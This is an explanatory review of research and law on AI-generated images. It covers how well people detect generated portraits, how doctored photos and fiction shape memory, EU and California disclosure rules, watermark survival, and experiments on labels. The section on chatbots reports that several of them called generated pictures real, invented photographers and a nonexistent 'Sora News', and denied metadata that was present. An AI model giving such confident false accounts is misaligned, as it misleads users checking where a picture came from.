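*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes a large web experiment that began in August 2025. Participants looked at one portrait at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. The generated portraits came from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. A reanalysis, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), reports that participants correctly identified 85.7% of the real photographs and 84.7% of the generated ones. They did better on Imagen 3's portraits (88.9%) than on ChatGPT-4o's (80.4%).

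About two-thirds of participants ticked a painting-like look as one of their clues. Developers have been removing that look, and the experiment used generators from July 2025 or earlier, so people would probably do worse with today's portraits.

People do much worse at recognizing generated pictures when someone selects hard ones. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) had 165 people sort real photographs from Midjourney pictures, 20 at a time, and they were right only 54% of the time. He chose 120 difficult cases, so 54% is a poor estimate for generated pictures in general. But a forger also picks the best of several attempts, so the figure may be a better guide to fakes that someone wants people to believe.

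Even 85% is less useful than it sounds. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 portraits in a social media feed are generated, and that users judge them as accurately as the participants did. They will call

0.847 × 100 ≈ 85 generated portraits fake

0.143 × 900 ≈ 129 real portraits fake

About 60% of the portraits that viewers call fake are real. Something similar may explain the comments on the Auschwitz museum's posts that call its archive photographs AI-generated.

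The participants also knew that some of the portraits were fake, while people scrolling through a feed get no such reminder. On the other hand, the participants had to decide alone. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) looks at a Reddit forum where users examine suspicious pictures together, and suggests that such groups may still succeed where individuals fail. That helps people only if they already doubt a picture enough to bring it to the forum.

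### Doctored photographs of public events

In *Changing History*, Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007) tested how altered photographs affect memories of real events. They showed 299 people, aged 19 to 84, genuine or doctored photographs of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protest in Beijing and a 2003 anti-war protest in Rome. According to Live Science's *Fake Photos Alter Real Memories*, the altered Beijing picture showed a crowd watching the lone man in front of the tanks. The altered Rome picture showed riot police and a masked protester among the marchers.

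People who saw the doctored Beijing photograph estimated that more people had taken part. Those who saw the doctored Rome photograph remembered the protest as more violent, with more damage and injuries, and said they were less inclined to join future protests.

An invented event can also seem familiar. In *False memories of fabricated political events*, Frenda, Knowles and colleagues (2013) analysed answers from 5,269 readers of the online magazine Slate. Each reader saw captioned photographs of three real political events and one of five false ones, such as Barack Obama shaking hands with the Iranian president. Half the readers said they remembered the false event, and 27% said they remembered seeing it. The share who said they remembered the false event ranged from 31% for George W. Bush entertaining a baseball player during Hurricane Katrina to 68% for an attack advertisement by Hillary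 Clinton.

Some of these memories were weak. When the researchers revealed that one of the events was false, 53% of those who had "remembered" it picked it out. The rest, 24% of the whole sample, did not. The 50% figure therefore probably includes many readers who said they remembered the event because they found it plausible.

Political leaning affected people's memory of two of the five events. Liberals had about three times conservatives' odds of remembering Bush's holiday, and conservatives had about twice liberals' odds of remembering having seen Obama's handshake. Only 5% of the readers called themselves conservative, so these ratios are imprecise. People who remembered more of the real events were more likely to remember the false one, so following the news did not protect them from false memories.

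The experiment can't show how much the photographs contributed, because every false event had both a photograph and a caption. The Bush picture showed him with the player, but only the caption placed the meeting during the hurricane. Other evidence suggests that pictures do add something. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of research on manipulated media, cites an experiment in which people found false text more credible with doctored photographs than without them.

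### Fakes that viewers can recognise

People may be influenced by a doctored photograph even when they can tell it is fake. Nash's *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs* reports three experiments based on the Beijing and Rome study, with 203, 174 and 217 British adults. The first used the torch relay before the 2012 London Olympics, and the other two used the 2011 royal wedding. An artist added protesters and police to photographs of cheering crowds.

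Some participants saw a convincing fake. Others saw one that carried a note saying it had been "Photoshopped", or one so clumsy that a police motorcycle had no front wheel. Everyone then estimated how many of every 1,000 spectators had come to protest. The median answers were:

| Event | Genuine photograph | Convincing fake | Labelled or clumsy fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torch relay | 5 | 35 | 10 |
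| Royal wedding, first experiment | 3 | 11 | 10 |
| Royal wedding, second experiment | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Nash combined the experiments using a measure equivalent to Cohen's d, which gives the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Compared with the genuine photographs, the effect was 0.70 for convincing fakes and 0.50 for recognisable ones. An effect of 0.70 means that a randomly chosen viewer of a convincing fake gives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen viewer of the genuine photograph about 69% of the time, compared with 50% if the fake had no effect.

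Nash concluded that recognising the fake did not reliably reduce its effect. However, the 95% interval for the difference between the two kinds of fake runs from zero to 0.40, so recognition might have removed none of the effect or more than half of it.

His results also only partly replicate those of the earlier study. Sacchi and colleagues had found significant effects in 16 of 27 tests. Nash found them for 8 of 28 questions across three experiments, and by far the clearest effect concerned protesters, whom the pictures showed directly. The fakes had no reliable effect on people's willingness to attend or protest at a similar event. Even with the largest change in the table, people still believed that 96.5% of the spectators supported the relay.

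### Memories of pictures that AI has edited

In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea with generative tools. In their study, 200 Americans looked at 24 photographs for two minutes, played Pac-Man for two minutes, and then viewed a second set of images. Depending on the group, they saw the same photographs, a version of the set in which AI had edited 12 of them, or five-second AI videos made from either the original or the edited photographs. The edits included a changed facial expression and an added military vehicle. Participants then answered questions about the original photographs.

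| Second set | False memories out of 12 | Confidence in them (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 2.27 | 4.5 |
| AI videos of the originals | 2.84 | 4.4 |
| AI-edited photographs | 3.77 | 5.0 |
| AI videos of the edited photographs | 4.64 | 5.4 |

Calculated from the published means and standard deviations, d is about 0.8 for the edited photographs and 1.2 for the videos made from them. These are large effects, but the design makes large effects more likely. Participants saw two versions of the same scene a few minutes apart and had to recall which details belonged to the first. Many errors may therefore come from mixing up two pictures, a narrower problem than believing in an event that never happened. Even people who saw the originals twice made more than two errors out of 12.

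Still, mixing up pictures can matter. A witness who photographs a street fight and later looks at a version that her phone has "improved" is in much the same position as the participants. (The researchers labelled the second set as enhanced in every group, so the experiment can't show whether the label helped.)

### Facts learned from stories and films

Readers know that a novel is invented, yet they learn facts from it. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, ran three experiments in which people read short stories with references to the real world and later took a general knowledge test. Correct references helped people answer correctly, and false ones led them to repeat the errors. Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic Effects of Drawing Attention to Story Errors*, describe the effect as robust even when an error contradicts a well-known fact.

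In *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning* (Butler, Zaromb and colleagues, 2009), students read accurate texts on historical topics and watched clips from popular films that agreed with the texts on some points and contradicted them on others. A week later they answered questions about the texts. The clips improved their recall where film and text agreed, but students often gave the film's version where the two disagreed. Some also believed they had read that version in the text, according to the British Psychological Society.

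The researchers tried two warnings. Telling students before a clip that popular films can be inaccurate didn't help. Warning them about the specific error "completely negated" the effect, Butler said in WashU's *Historical movies help students learn*. "Completely" may be too strong for a study of only 54 undergraduates (Education Week, 2009), but the difference makes sense because the specific warning told students what really happened, so they had a correct answer to remember.

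Later attempts to make people more alert support that explanation. In a follow-up study, Umanath, Butler and Marsh (2012) asked viewers to watch for inaccuracies, but the viewers learned just as many errors. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), general warnings also failed with written stories, even when the stories were easy to read. Eslick and colleagues found that drawing attention to errors can backfire. For the story in which a jury convicts Joseph Ettor, telling people "the jury acquitted him" should therefore work better than telling them "this story may contain mistakes". An AI label on a picture is more like the second warning.

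### Forgetting where a belief came from

The usual explanation is source monitoring. People infer where a memory came from by how vivid, detailed and familiar it seems, because they don't store a reliable record of its origin. They can therefore mistake a vivid scene from a film for something they learned from a textbook. Just after reading a story, people can usually identify which facts came from it, but they are less accurate a week later.

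If the content of a story lasts longer in memory than its source, a false claim could become more persuasive with time, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. Let c be the share of readers who still remember a claim, and s the share of those who remember that it came from fiction. If only readers who have forgotten the source believe the claim, the share who believe it is

c × (1 − s)

With made-up values of 0.9 for both c and s just after reading, 9% of people believe the claim. If c falls to 0.6 and s to 0.3 after two weeks, 42% believe it, even though fewer people remember it.

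In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, Appel and Richter (2007) tested whether fiction becomes more persuasive over time, using 81 people in Germany. Most read a 19-page story about a student's kidnapping in which characters make eight true claims and eight false ones, such as that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. The others read an unrelated story. Half the participants rated their agreement with such claims on a nine-point scale immediately, and half did so two weeks later. The false claims lowered agreement with the truth by 0.34 points immediately and by 0.61 points after two weeks. People who enjoy thinking things through were affected as much as anyone else.

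The evidence for growth is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Each of the two figures has a standard error of 0.13, so the increase of 0.27 has a standard error of

√(0.13² + 0.13²) ≈ 0.18

An increase of 1.5 standard errors could easily arise by chance. Appel and Richter's significant result concerns the gap between true and false statements, which widened partly because agreement after reading true statements rose slightly. The data show fairly clearly that the effect was still there after two weeks, but only suggest that it grew.

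Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, called sleeper effects "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate" and ran 16 experiments to find out when they occur. Appel and Richter didn't test whether readers had forgotten the source. They proposed reminding readers of the story before asking for their beliefs, which should remove the effect if forgetting causes it.

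Participants in the photograph experiments answered moments after seeing the pictures, so forgetting can't explain the results. Nash suggests that a picture of protesters makes the idea of unrest feel familiar, or reminds the viewer of protests seen elsewhere. Strange, Garry and colleagues found that photographs immediately led people to remember false news headlines, and attribute this to familiarity. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) argues that source monitoring alone can't explain how people remember fiction either. There are probably at least two processes involved, one immediate and one that takes days.

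### From the laboratory to a feed

The pace of these experiments was similar to scrolling, with two minutes for 24 photographs, or five seconds each. But Nash's participants saw their one picture twice and had to write down what it showed, which is far more attention than most posts get.

Experimenters also decide what people see. Slate asked its readers not to look anything up, and they had some reason to trust a news magazine's captions. On social media, a comment or a genuine photograph may contradict the fake within minutes, which would weaken the effect, at least for people who see the correction. But the same picture can appear in a feed many times, and a friend may share it, both of which would strengthen the effect. Feeds also tend to show people posts that suit their views, and the results for Bush and Obama suggest that such material is easier to "remember".

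A larger gap is that all the picture experiments above tested people within one session, while the tests after one or two weeks used films and stories. The results therefore don't establish how long a doctored photograph seen once in a feed affects a viewer's beliefs. Changing a person's estimate is also very different from changing their vote, so Simon and Altay's finding that generated content had little influence on the 2024 elections is compatible with every experiment described here.

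The laboratory evidence best supports the modest claim that a picture can change what people believe about the details it shows, such as how many protesters lined a route. The experiments may understate the effect for distant history. Nash's participants said they remembered the torch relay and the royal wedding quite well, so they had other memories to compare with his fakes. Someone who has never heard of the Lawrence strike has no such memories, and may never learn anything about it beyond the slogan on the generated banner.

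## Disclosure rules, hidden marks and how they get lost

Someone who has never heard of the Lawrence strike can't tell that the slogan on the banner is invented, but a mark could at least show them that the picture is AI-generated. The European Union and California now require such marks. A disclosure label is a notice visible to the audience. Provenance metadata is information attached to a file about its origin and edits, while a watermark is a visible or hidden signal in the content itself.

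### What the EU's AI Act requires

The law set out in the European Commission's *Article 50* divides disclosure duties between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them professionally.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Mark generated pictures, video, sound and text so that software can detect them | Providers | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
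| Disclose that a deepfake is generated or altered | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose that published text on a matter of public interest is generated or altered, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |

The December date comes from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 and also postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028. The extra time for older generators has run out (William Fry, *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline*, 2026), so all three duties apply in full. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

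Many of the people who spread invented pictures have no duty under these rules. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and posts them on social media is outside the Act, unless they regularly earn money from it. People who only share what others made aren't deployers either, according to William Fry. The operators who earned money from invented portraits of Auschwitz victims would therefore probably need to label new ones, but a reader who shares a portrait would not. Nobody has to label content generated before 2 August 2026, including all the portraits from 2025.

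### Deepfakes, satire and fiction

The Act defines a deepfake as generated or altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. In guidelines published in July, the European Commission (2026) interprets "existing" to include any subject that could plausibly have existed, so an invented striker in Lawrence counts but a dragon doesn't. The maker's intention is irrelevant, so the rule covers honest tributes as well as forgeries.

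Deployers have to consider what their foreseeable audience will expect, including any children or elderly people in it. A photorealistic style makes a picture more likely to count as a deepfake but isn't decisive. A generated cartoon of an existing picture of a historical event doesn't count, so stylisation can remove the duty to label a picture.

The disclosure duty is lighter for deepfakes in "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works. Their makers must still disclose them, but in a way that doesn't "hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". A filmmaker could presumably put the notice in the titles instead of across every shot.

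The European Commission applies the word "evidently" strictly. If the audience might be unsure whether a work is fiction, the full duty applies, and a work that both informs and entertains is treated as informative. A humorous picture that criticises a politician's decisions gets the lighter treatment, but a picture that merely implies a celebrity did something does not. The guidelines also exclude realistic generated videos of the Holocaust shared on public social media from the lighter treatment. This supports the German memorials' demand for labels, at least where the person posting is a professional.

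Many cases fall between these examples. EU law doesn't cover the Texas mailer that showed Ken Paxton eating ice cream with a leading Democrat, but the mailer would be a hard case under this test. It criticises a politician, and some voters would see the joke, but others would think the outing took place. On a strict reading, that uncertainty alone should require the full label.

The guidelines say that inauthentic representations of people in documentaries are likely to mislead, and the rule about informative works supports the same conclusion. A film like *14th*, which makes people in old photographs blink and laugh, would therefore probably need standard labels in the EU if its makers had generated the movement after 2 August.

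Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) summarises the 10 June version. Deployers who sign it promise to use an icon or label that people notice immediately under normal conditions, usually embedded in the content. For evidently fictional works, they promise to make the disclosure in a way that preserves the work's quality and normal use.

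The European Commission doesn't expect deployers to plan for people who share their content beyond its foreseeable audience. A publisher who puts the generated strikers on a novel's cover, with a credit line inside the book, has probably done enough. If a reader then posts only the cover picture, the credit line is lost, but neither the publisher nor the reader has broken the rule.

### The exception for reviewed text

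Generated text needs a label only if it informs the public about matters such as politics, health or justice. The guidelines exclude fantasy novels and news summaries that only the person who requested them can see. The invented newspaper report about Rosa Bianchi therefore needs no label as long as it stays in the pupil's chat window.

A publisher doesn't have to label a text if someone takes responsibility for publishing it and either a person with relevant knowledge reviews it or an editor controls its substance. The review must at least check the facts. A spelling check, a second AI system or a quick approval doesn't count. The exception no longer applies if AI changes the substance after an editor has signed off. One example in the guidelines of a text that needs a label is an unreviewed, self-published book on climate change.

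The Chicago Sun-Times's summer reading list shows why this exception is sensible. (The Act wouldn't normally cover an American newspaper, and a list of novels may not be a matter of public interest.) The list wouldn't have qualified for the exception without a review, and a proper review would have caught the invented books. That would have helped readers much more than a notice that AI had been used.

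The rule would be less effective against a column by the invented freelancer Ervin B. Hoskins, because a fact-checked column doesn't need a label even if its author doesn't exist.

Providers also have to mark text in a way that software can detect. One well-known method slightly favours certain words according to a secret key, so a program with the key finds more of them than chance would produce. The program has plenty of words to count in a long report but few in a single invented quotation. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic explained in August how it would mark Claude's text, and that experts rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

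### California, and a parody with a very large label

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. It originally covered generators with more than a million monthly users, but an amendment signed on 30 September removed that threshold. According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026), providers must put a hidden, or "latent", disclosure in pictures, video and audio where technically feasible. It records the provider, the system and version, the time, a unique identifier for the content, and whether the system created or altered it. Providers must also offer the public a free tool to check for the disclosure.

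The act doesn't require marks in text, as TechInformed notes, so it wouldn't help anyone recognise the Lawrence news report as AI-generated. It also excludes products that provide only games, films or television that users didn't make. Otherwise its rules on hidden marks are much the same for satire and forgery. That shouldn't hurt satire much, because a hidden mark doesn't interrupt the joke.

From January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data they find in a file. CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) explains that they must let users view or download the data instead of removing it. Qualifying cameras and phones will have to attach provenance data from 2028, according to EIN Presswire's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026).

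Compliance Week reports that an early investigation by the publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS found that some companies weren't following the law and several platforms still had no detection tool.

California had less success with visible labels on political deepfakes. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement with a cloned voice. Two months later the state passed a law against materially deceptive election content. It allowed satire only with a label, and in a video the label's text had to be at least as large as any other text. Kohls sued, and in October 2024 a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the law, finding that a label of that size would fill the screen in videos like Kohls's and obscure the message. He struck the law down in August 2025 on free speech grounds. That month he also ruled against a companion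 law that required platforms to remove or label such content, because it conflicted with the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post.

The EU's lighter duty avoids the problem with type size because it lets a satirist choose a less intrusive notice. But such a notice is also easy to lose when someone copies a clip, and satire often reaches people that way.

The United States has no general federal disclosure rule. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* reports that neither chamber of Congress had considered legislation on AI-generated images outside the context of sexual abuse. New York and California have passed laws on advertisements with "synthetic performers", generated people who don't depict anyone real. The National Law Review's *The Ad Agency's New Helping Hand* notes that advertisements for expressive works such as animated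 films are exempt. These laws are unusual because they require advertisers to disclose that a person is invented, which is closer to a label for fiction than a general notice about AI.

### One picture on its way to a feed

If the publisher's designer made the picture of the Lawrence strikers with ChatGPT, the file would initially have two hidden marks and no visible one.

One kind of hidden mark is metadata in the C2PA format, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The generator computes a short fingerprint of the picture, then uses a secret key to sign the fingerprint and a statement of where the picture came from. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later alters the picture, the fingerprint no longer matches. If the metadata is lost, the picture's origin can't be checked this way.

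SynthID is an invisible watermark that Google developed and OpenAI adopted in 2026. OpenAI describes the watermark and metadata as complementary, because metadata can contain more information but the watermark can survive screenshots and other changes.

A simplified watermark shows why. Suppose the generator makes each pixel brighter or darker by a tiny amount a, following a secret pattern. The detector compares the pixels with the pattern and adds up the agreement. In an unmarked picture the matches and mismatches mostly cancel out, but in a marked one they accumulate. If σ is the ordinary variation in brightness between pixels and n is the number of pixels, the signal stands out from chance by

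z = a√n ÷ σ

standard deviations. With a = 1, σ = 50 and a million pixels, z is 20. If someone keeps only a tenth of the picture, z falls to 6.3, which is still clear, but a hundredth of it leaves a z of only 2. SynthID uses trained neural networks instead of a fixed pattern like this, but any watermark spread across a picture gets harder to detect as the piece gets smaller.

A detector can also flag unmarked pictures by chance. With a threshold of z = 4, it would flag about 3 in 100,000, so a platform that checked a billion genuine photographs would wrongly flag about 32,000. Raising the threshold would reduce these errors, but the detector would then miss more small pieces of generated pictures.

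Now a reader takes a screenshot of the cover on a bookshop's website, crops out the title and posts the crowd scene. The different marks fare roughly like this:

| Mark | Screenshot | Crop | New upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible mark in the picture | Stays if it is in view | Stays if it is in the part kept | Stays |
| C2PA metadata | Lost, because a screenshot is a new file | Depends on the editing program | Depends on the platform |
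| Hidden watermark | Often survives, according to OpenAI | Weaker in a small piece | Often survives |
| Platform's own label | Lost unless it is in view | Usually lost | Needs a new check or the user's own declaration |

Watermarks sometimes survive sharing. Fact-checkers found OpenAI's watermark in the picture of suspects near RAF Fairford after it had spread online. They had a reason to look, but someone scrolling past the picture of the strikers will learn where it came from only if the platform checks it and displays the result.

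Platforms often don't label AI-generated content. In 2025 Indicator posted 516 generated pictures and videos on five large platforms, which correctly labeled only about 30% of them. More than half of the concentration-camp posts in the Hamburg memorials' collection from 2026 had no label. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a picture is real.

The same goes for a detector that finds no mark. Take 1,000 pictures, of which 200 are generated. If the detector recognises 90 of these and never flags a real photograph, 110 of the remaining 910 pictures are still generated. A clean result therefore reduces the chance that a picture is generated only from 20% to

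110 ÷ 910 ≈ 12%

OpenAI says people create more than 3 billion images a week with its tools. Even if only 1% of them lost every mark, that would add more than 30 million unmarked images each week.

### Chatbots that don't look for the marks

Many people who doubt a picture ask a chatbot about it. The Brennan Center's researchers tried this with generated election pictures, and Lawrence Norden told Hendrix that the chatbots were "uniformly bad" at recognising them. Some labelled pictures as real even though their own company's tools had made them. They also invented details, linking pictures to real events and even crediting them to real photographers.

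Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, reported on 5 October that most chatbots weren't checking for the digital labels that California's law requires.

NewsGuard's test of Sora videos shows how much the chatbots depended on marks they could see. Its analysts made 20 videos of false claims and asked three chatbots about each one, both whether it was real and whether AI had generated it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* gives the shares of wrong answers:

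| Chatbot | Visible Sora mark present | Visible mark removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 30% | 95% |
| ChatGPT | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| Gemini | 0% | 78% |

The percentages are consistent with 40 answers per chatbot, so ChatGPT's 7.5% would be three mistakes. The test is small, but the difference between the columns is far too large to be chance. In one answer, Grok identified the Sora mark as the logo of "Sora News", a broadcaster that doesn't exist. Free services that remove the mark appeared within weeks of Sora's launch, so the second column better indicates what a determined forger could achieve.

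The Decoder also found that the hidden metadata survived one ordinary way of saving a Sora video but not another. ChatGPT reported that the file had no such metadata even when it did.

A chatbot that judges a picture only by what it shows has the same problem as a human viewer, and the task gets harder as image generators improve. Full Fact found that most of the models it tested accepted as real a generated picture of a broken cabin window on a Ryanair flight. Grok, ChatGPT and two Gemini models also accepted a generated picture of the Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission. Both pictures concerned real, recent events, so a search for the event would have seemed to confirm them.

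The remedy is fairly simple in principle, since a company can have its chatbot run a detector before answering. But Norden points out that California doesn't require companies to make marks that other companies' tools can read. OpenAI's public tool looks for C2PA metadata and for SynthID watermarks from OpenAI. If it finds neither, the picture may still come from a generator whose hidden mark the tool can't read. Providers who sign the European code, by contrast, promise detection methods that work across different systems.

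These limits make a visible watermark more important, but Gemini's pictures no longer had one when the Brennan Center repeated its tests in October. People may still be able to establish where such a picture came from with Google's own detection tool, but only if they think to check. A visible mark can be seen at a glance, and NewsGuard's test suggests that it helps other companies' chatbots too.

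Google probably didn't need the visible mark to comply with either law. The EU requires providers to add marks that software can read and leaves visible labels to deployers. Mondaq's *Generative AI Disclaimers* explains that California's original act required providers to let users add a visible disclosure. The act didn't require one on every picture, and a forger won't choose to add one.

### Generated is not the same as fictional

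Better detection would still only establish where a picture came from. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes the state's plan as labelling all generated content "fake" and much of the rest "real". That wording treats origin and truth as one thing, but they can come apart in both directions:

| | Generated by AI | Not generated by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Audience knows it is fiction | The strikers on a novel's cover | A still from a feature film about the strike |
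| Audience takes it for a record | The strikers in an unlabelled post | An archive photograph with the wrong date |

A mark of origin shows which column an item belongs in, but it can't show whether the item belongs in the bottom row, where the misinformation is. A camera that signs its pictures would correctly mark the film still as a genuine photograph, but the signature can't show that the strikers are actors.

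Generated content can also be accurate. The European Commission gives the example of a science presenter in front of an AI-made animation that shows how far glaciers have retreated. Its guidelines distinguish authenticity (where content came from) from truthfulness (whether its claims are correct). A deepfake can mislead about either, but the label required by Article 50 discloses only that AI generated or altered it. A museum's careful AI reconstruction and a forger's invented massacre could carry the same wording, and only a record of sources and guesses, such as paradata, would show the difference.

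Developers could add a metadata field that marks a picture as fiction. California doesn't require this in a hidden disclosure, because software can record when it made a picture but not what people will use it for. The publisher would have to fill in the field. A forger could leave it blank, but it would still help an honest publisher whose readers share the cover. However, watermarks hold less information than metadata, so the word "fiction" would probably be in the metadata, which a screenshot leaves out.

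## What labels do to belief

Suppose a platform finds the hidden mark in the picture of the Lawrence strikers and puts "AI-generated" underneath. Experiments have found fairly consistently that such a label makes people slightly more doubtful when the picture supports a false claim. The results are less consistent for true claims and for pictures without a label.

### How a picture was made, or whether it misleads

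In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) distinguish process labels, which tell viewers how a picture was made, from harm labels, which warn that it may mislead. In October 2023 they showed each of 3,223 Americans one social media post with an AI-generated picture that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some saw no label, and the rest saw one of four labels in a small banner below the picture. Everyone rated how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated their belief in the post's claim.

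Every label reduced belief. "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. These effects are small. If people who saw no label were randomly paired with people who saw "AI-generated", the person who saw no label would believe the claim more in only about 54% of pairs.

Those labels differed in several ways at once, so in December 2023 the researchers ran a second experiment with 4,356 other Americans in which they combined set phrases. The effects of three of the labels on belief were:

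| Wording | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| "generated using artificial intelligence" | about −0.23 |
| "could mislead people" | about −0.21 |
| Both | −0.34 |

The first two figures were calculated from published averages. If the effects added up, the combined label would have lowered belief by 0.44. The shortfall could be chance, or people may have taken partly the same message from both phrases. Viewers seem to treat "made with AI" as a reason to doubt the claim itself.

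Process labels had much less effect on sharing. The "AI-generated" label changed people's stated willingness to share by 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. The other three labels in the first experiment did reduce willingness to share. If people behave as they say they would, many will pass on a picture they have begun to doubt, and the copy they share may have no label.

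Wittenberg and colleagues showed participants only misleading pictures, so a participant who distrusted everything would have got every answer right. To find out whether labels improve judgement, researchers also have to show people true claims and real photographs.

### True claims with AI pictures, false claims with real ones

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, did this in April 2025 with 1,354 people, half from the US and half from the EU. Each person judged whether 24 posts were true, six of each type in the table below. A control group saw no labels. A second group saw "AI-generated" on every AI picture. In a third group the labels contained errors, so that two of the six posts of each type either lacked a label they should have had or carried one they shouldn't have. Compared with the control group,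 the two groups with labels responded as follows:

| | AI-generated picture | Human-made picture |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | Believed it less | No clear change |
| False claim | Believed it less | Believed it more |

The intended benefit of labels was modest. People correctly rejected false claims paired with AI pictures 84.9% of the time with labels and 82.1% without. They already rejected most of these posts without labels, which left little room for improvement.

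To measure how well people told true claims from false ones overall, the researchers used

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

where H is the share of true claims that a person calls true, FA is the share of false claims that the person calls true, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who can't tell the difference scores 0. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Participants believed 43% of the true claims without labels and 41% with them, but 28% of the false ones either way.

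Labels made people very slightly worse at the task overall. The difference was barely statistically significant, and it depends on the mix of posts. On a platform where most AI pictures support false claims, the same labels could easily help more than they hurt.

The labels lowered belief in true claims, which is a problem for anyone who uses generated pictures honestly. A museum that labels its reconstruction "AI-generated" may make visitors doubt the documented parts as well as the guesses. But this part of the experiment was somewhat artificial, because Höltervennhoff and colleagues couldn't find enough true posts with AI pictures and instead rewrote the captions of false ones to make them true.

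The increased belief in false claims paired with real photographs is harder to explain. An old photograph with a false caption correctly gets no AI label, but some viewers may take the missing label as a sign that somebody has checked the post. Labels may also make people look for AI and forget about older forms of deception. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

The researchers also held focus groups with 18 people, and one group worried that wrongly labelled historical photographs could make people question events such as the Holocaust. In the survey, participants who saw labelling errors judged posts with human-made pictures about as well as those who saw correct labels, so there is no evidence yet that a few errors cause this harm. However, the survey did not test archive photographs of a contested event, and people already call the Auschwitz museum's genuine photographs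 fake.

### The implied authenticity effect

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested whether labels on some pictures make the others seem more authentic. In April 2025 they showed 877 Germans 12 Instagram-style posts, half with real news photographs and half with pictures generated or altered with AI. In two of three groups, three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random, had a label. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

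Labeling pictures reduced their ratings by about 0.09, or 0.27–0.28 standard deviations. The "AI-generated" and "Misleading" labels worked equally well, but this doesn't settle whether process labels work as well as harm labels, because the "Misleading" label also disclosed that the media came from AI.

People who had seen labels on other pictures rated unlabelled pictures 0.019 higher. The increase was 0.024 for real photographs, which was statistically significant, and 0.011 for unlabelled AI pictures, which was not. An effect confined to real photographs of real events would be an improvement, since people would be trusting pictures that deserve it. Pawelczyk and colleagues had too few participants to establish that the effect is confined in this way.

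It is still possible to estimate when labelling does more good than harm. Let c be the share of AI pictures that a platform labels, and take the whole 0.019 as the increase for those it misses, which is a cautious assumption. The average change in belief in AI pictures is then

−0.092 × c + 0.019 × (1 − c)

which is negative if c is above about 17%. Even with the highest increase that fits the data, 0.031, the threshold is only about 25%. Platforms correctly labelled about 30% of the posts in Indicator's 2025 audit, so labelling would still have reduced belief in AI pictures on average, by roughly 0.014. This assumes that the increase is the same however many pictures have labels. It also leaves out real photographs with false captions, which the German study didn't include.

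The two studies found different effects on true posts with real photographs. Labels on other posts made the German participants trust these slightly more, but had no clear effect on the participants in the US and EU. Differences in the tasks could explain this. Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked the US and EU participants to judge the whole claim and told them to identify false ones, which may have kept them suspicious of everything. The German participants only had to decide whether an event had happened, and a photograph that looks authentic is nearly enough to answer that question.

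### Fact-checkers, readers or the platform

Who applies a label might matter as much as its wording. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, showed each of 1,018 Dutch adults one post with a picture made by Grok. It either exaggerated the effects of climate change, for instance by showing the Frisian Islands under water, or showed an invented scene about refugees. Three groups saw a notice headed "Made with AI", one from fact-checkers, or a community note, which other users of a platform write. All three notices stated that AI had created the photograph and that the claim was misleading. The experiment therefore compared sources and didn't test a pure process label. On seven-point scales, the averages were:

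| Notice | Credibility of the picture | Agreement with the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.72 | 3.07 |
| "Made with AI" | 3.50 | 2.84 |
| Fact-check | 3.46 | 2.76 |
| Community note | 3.33 | 2.69 |

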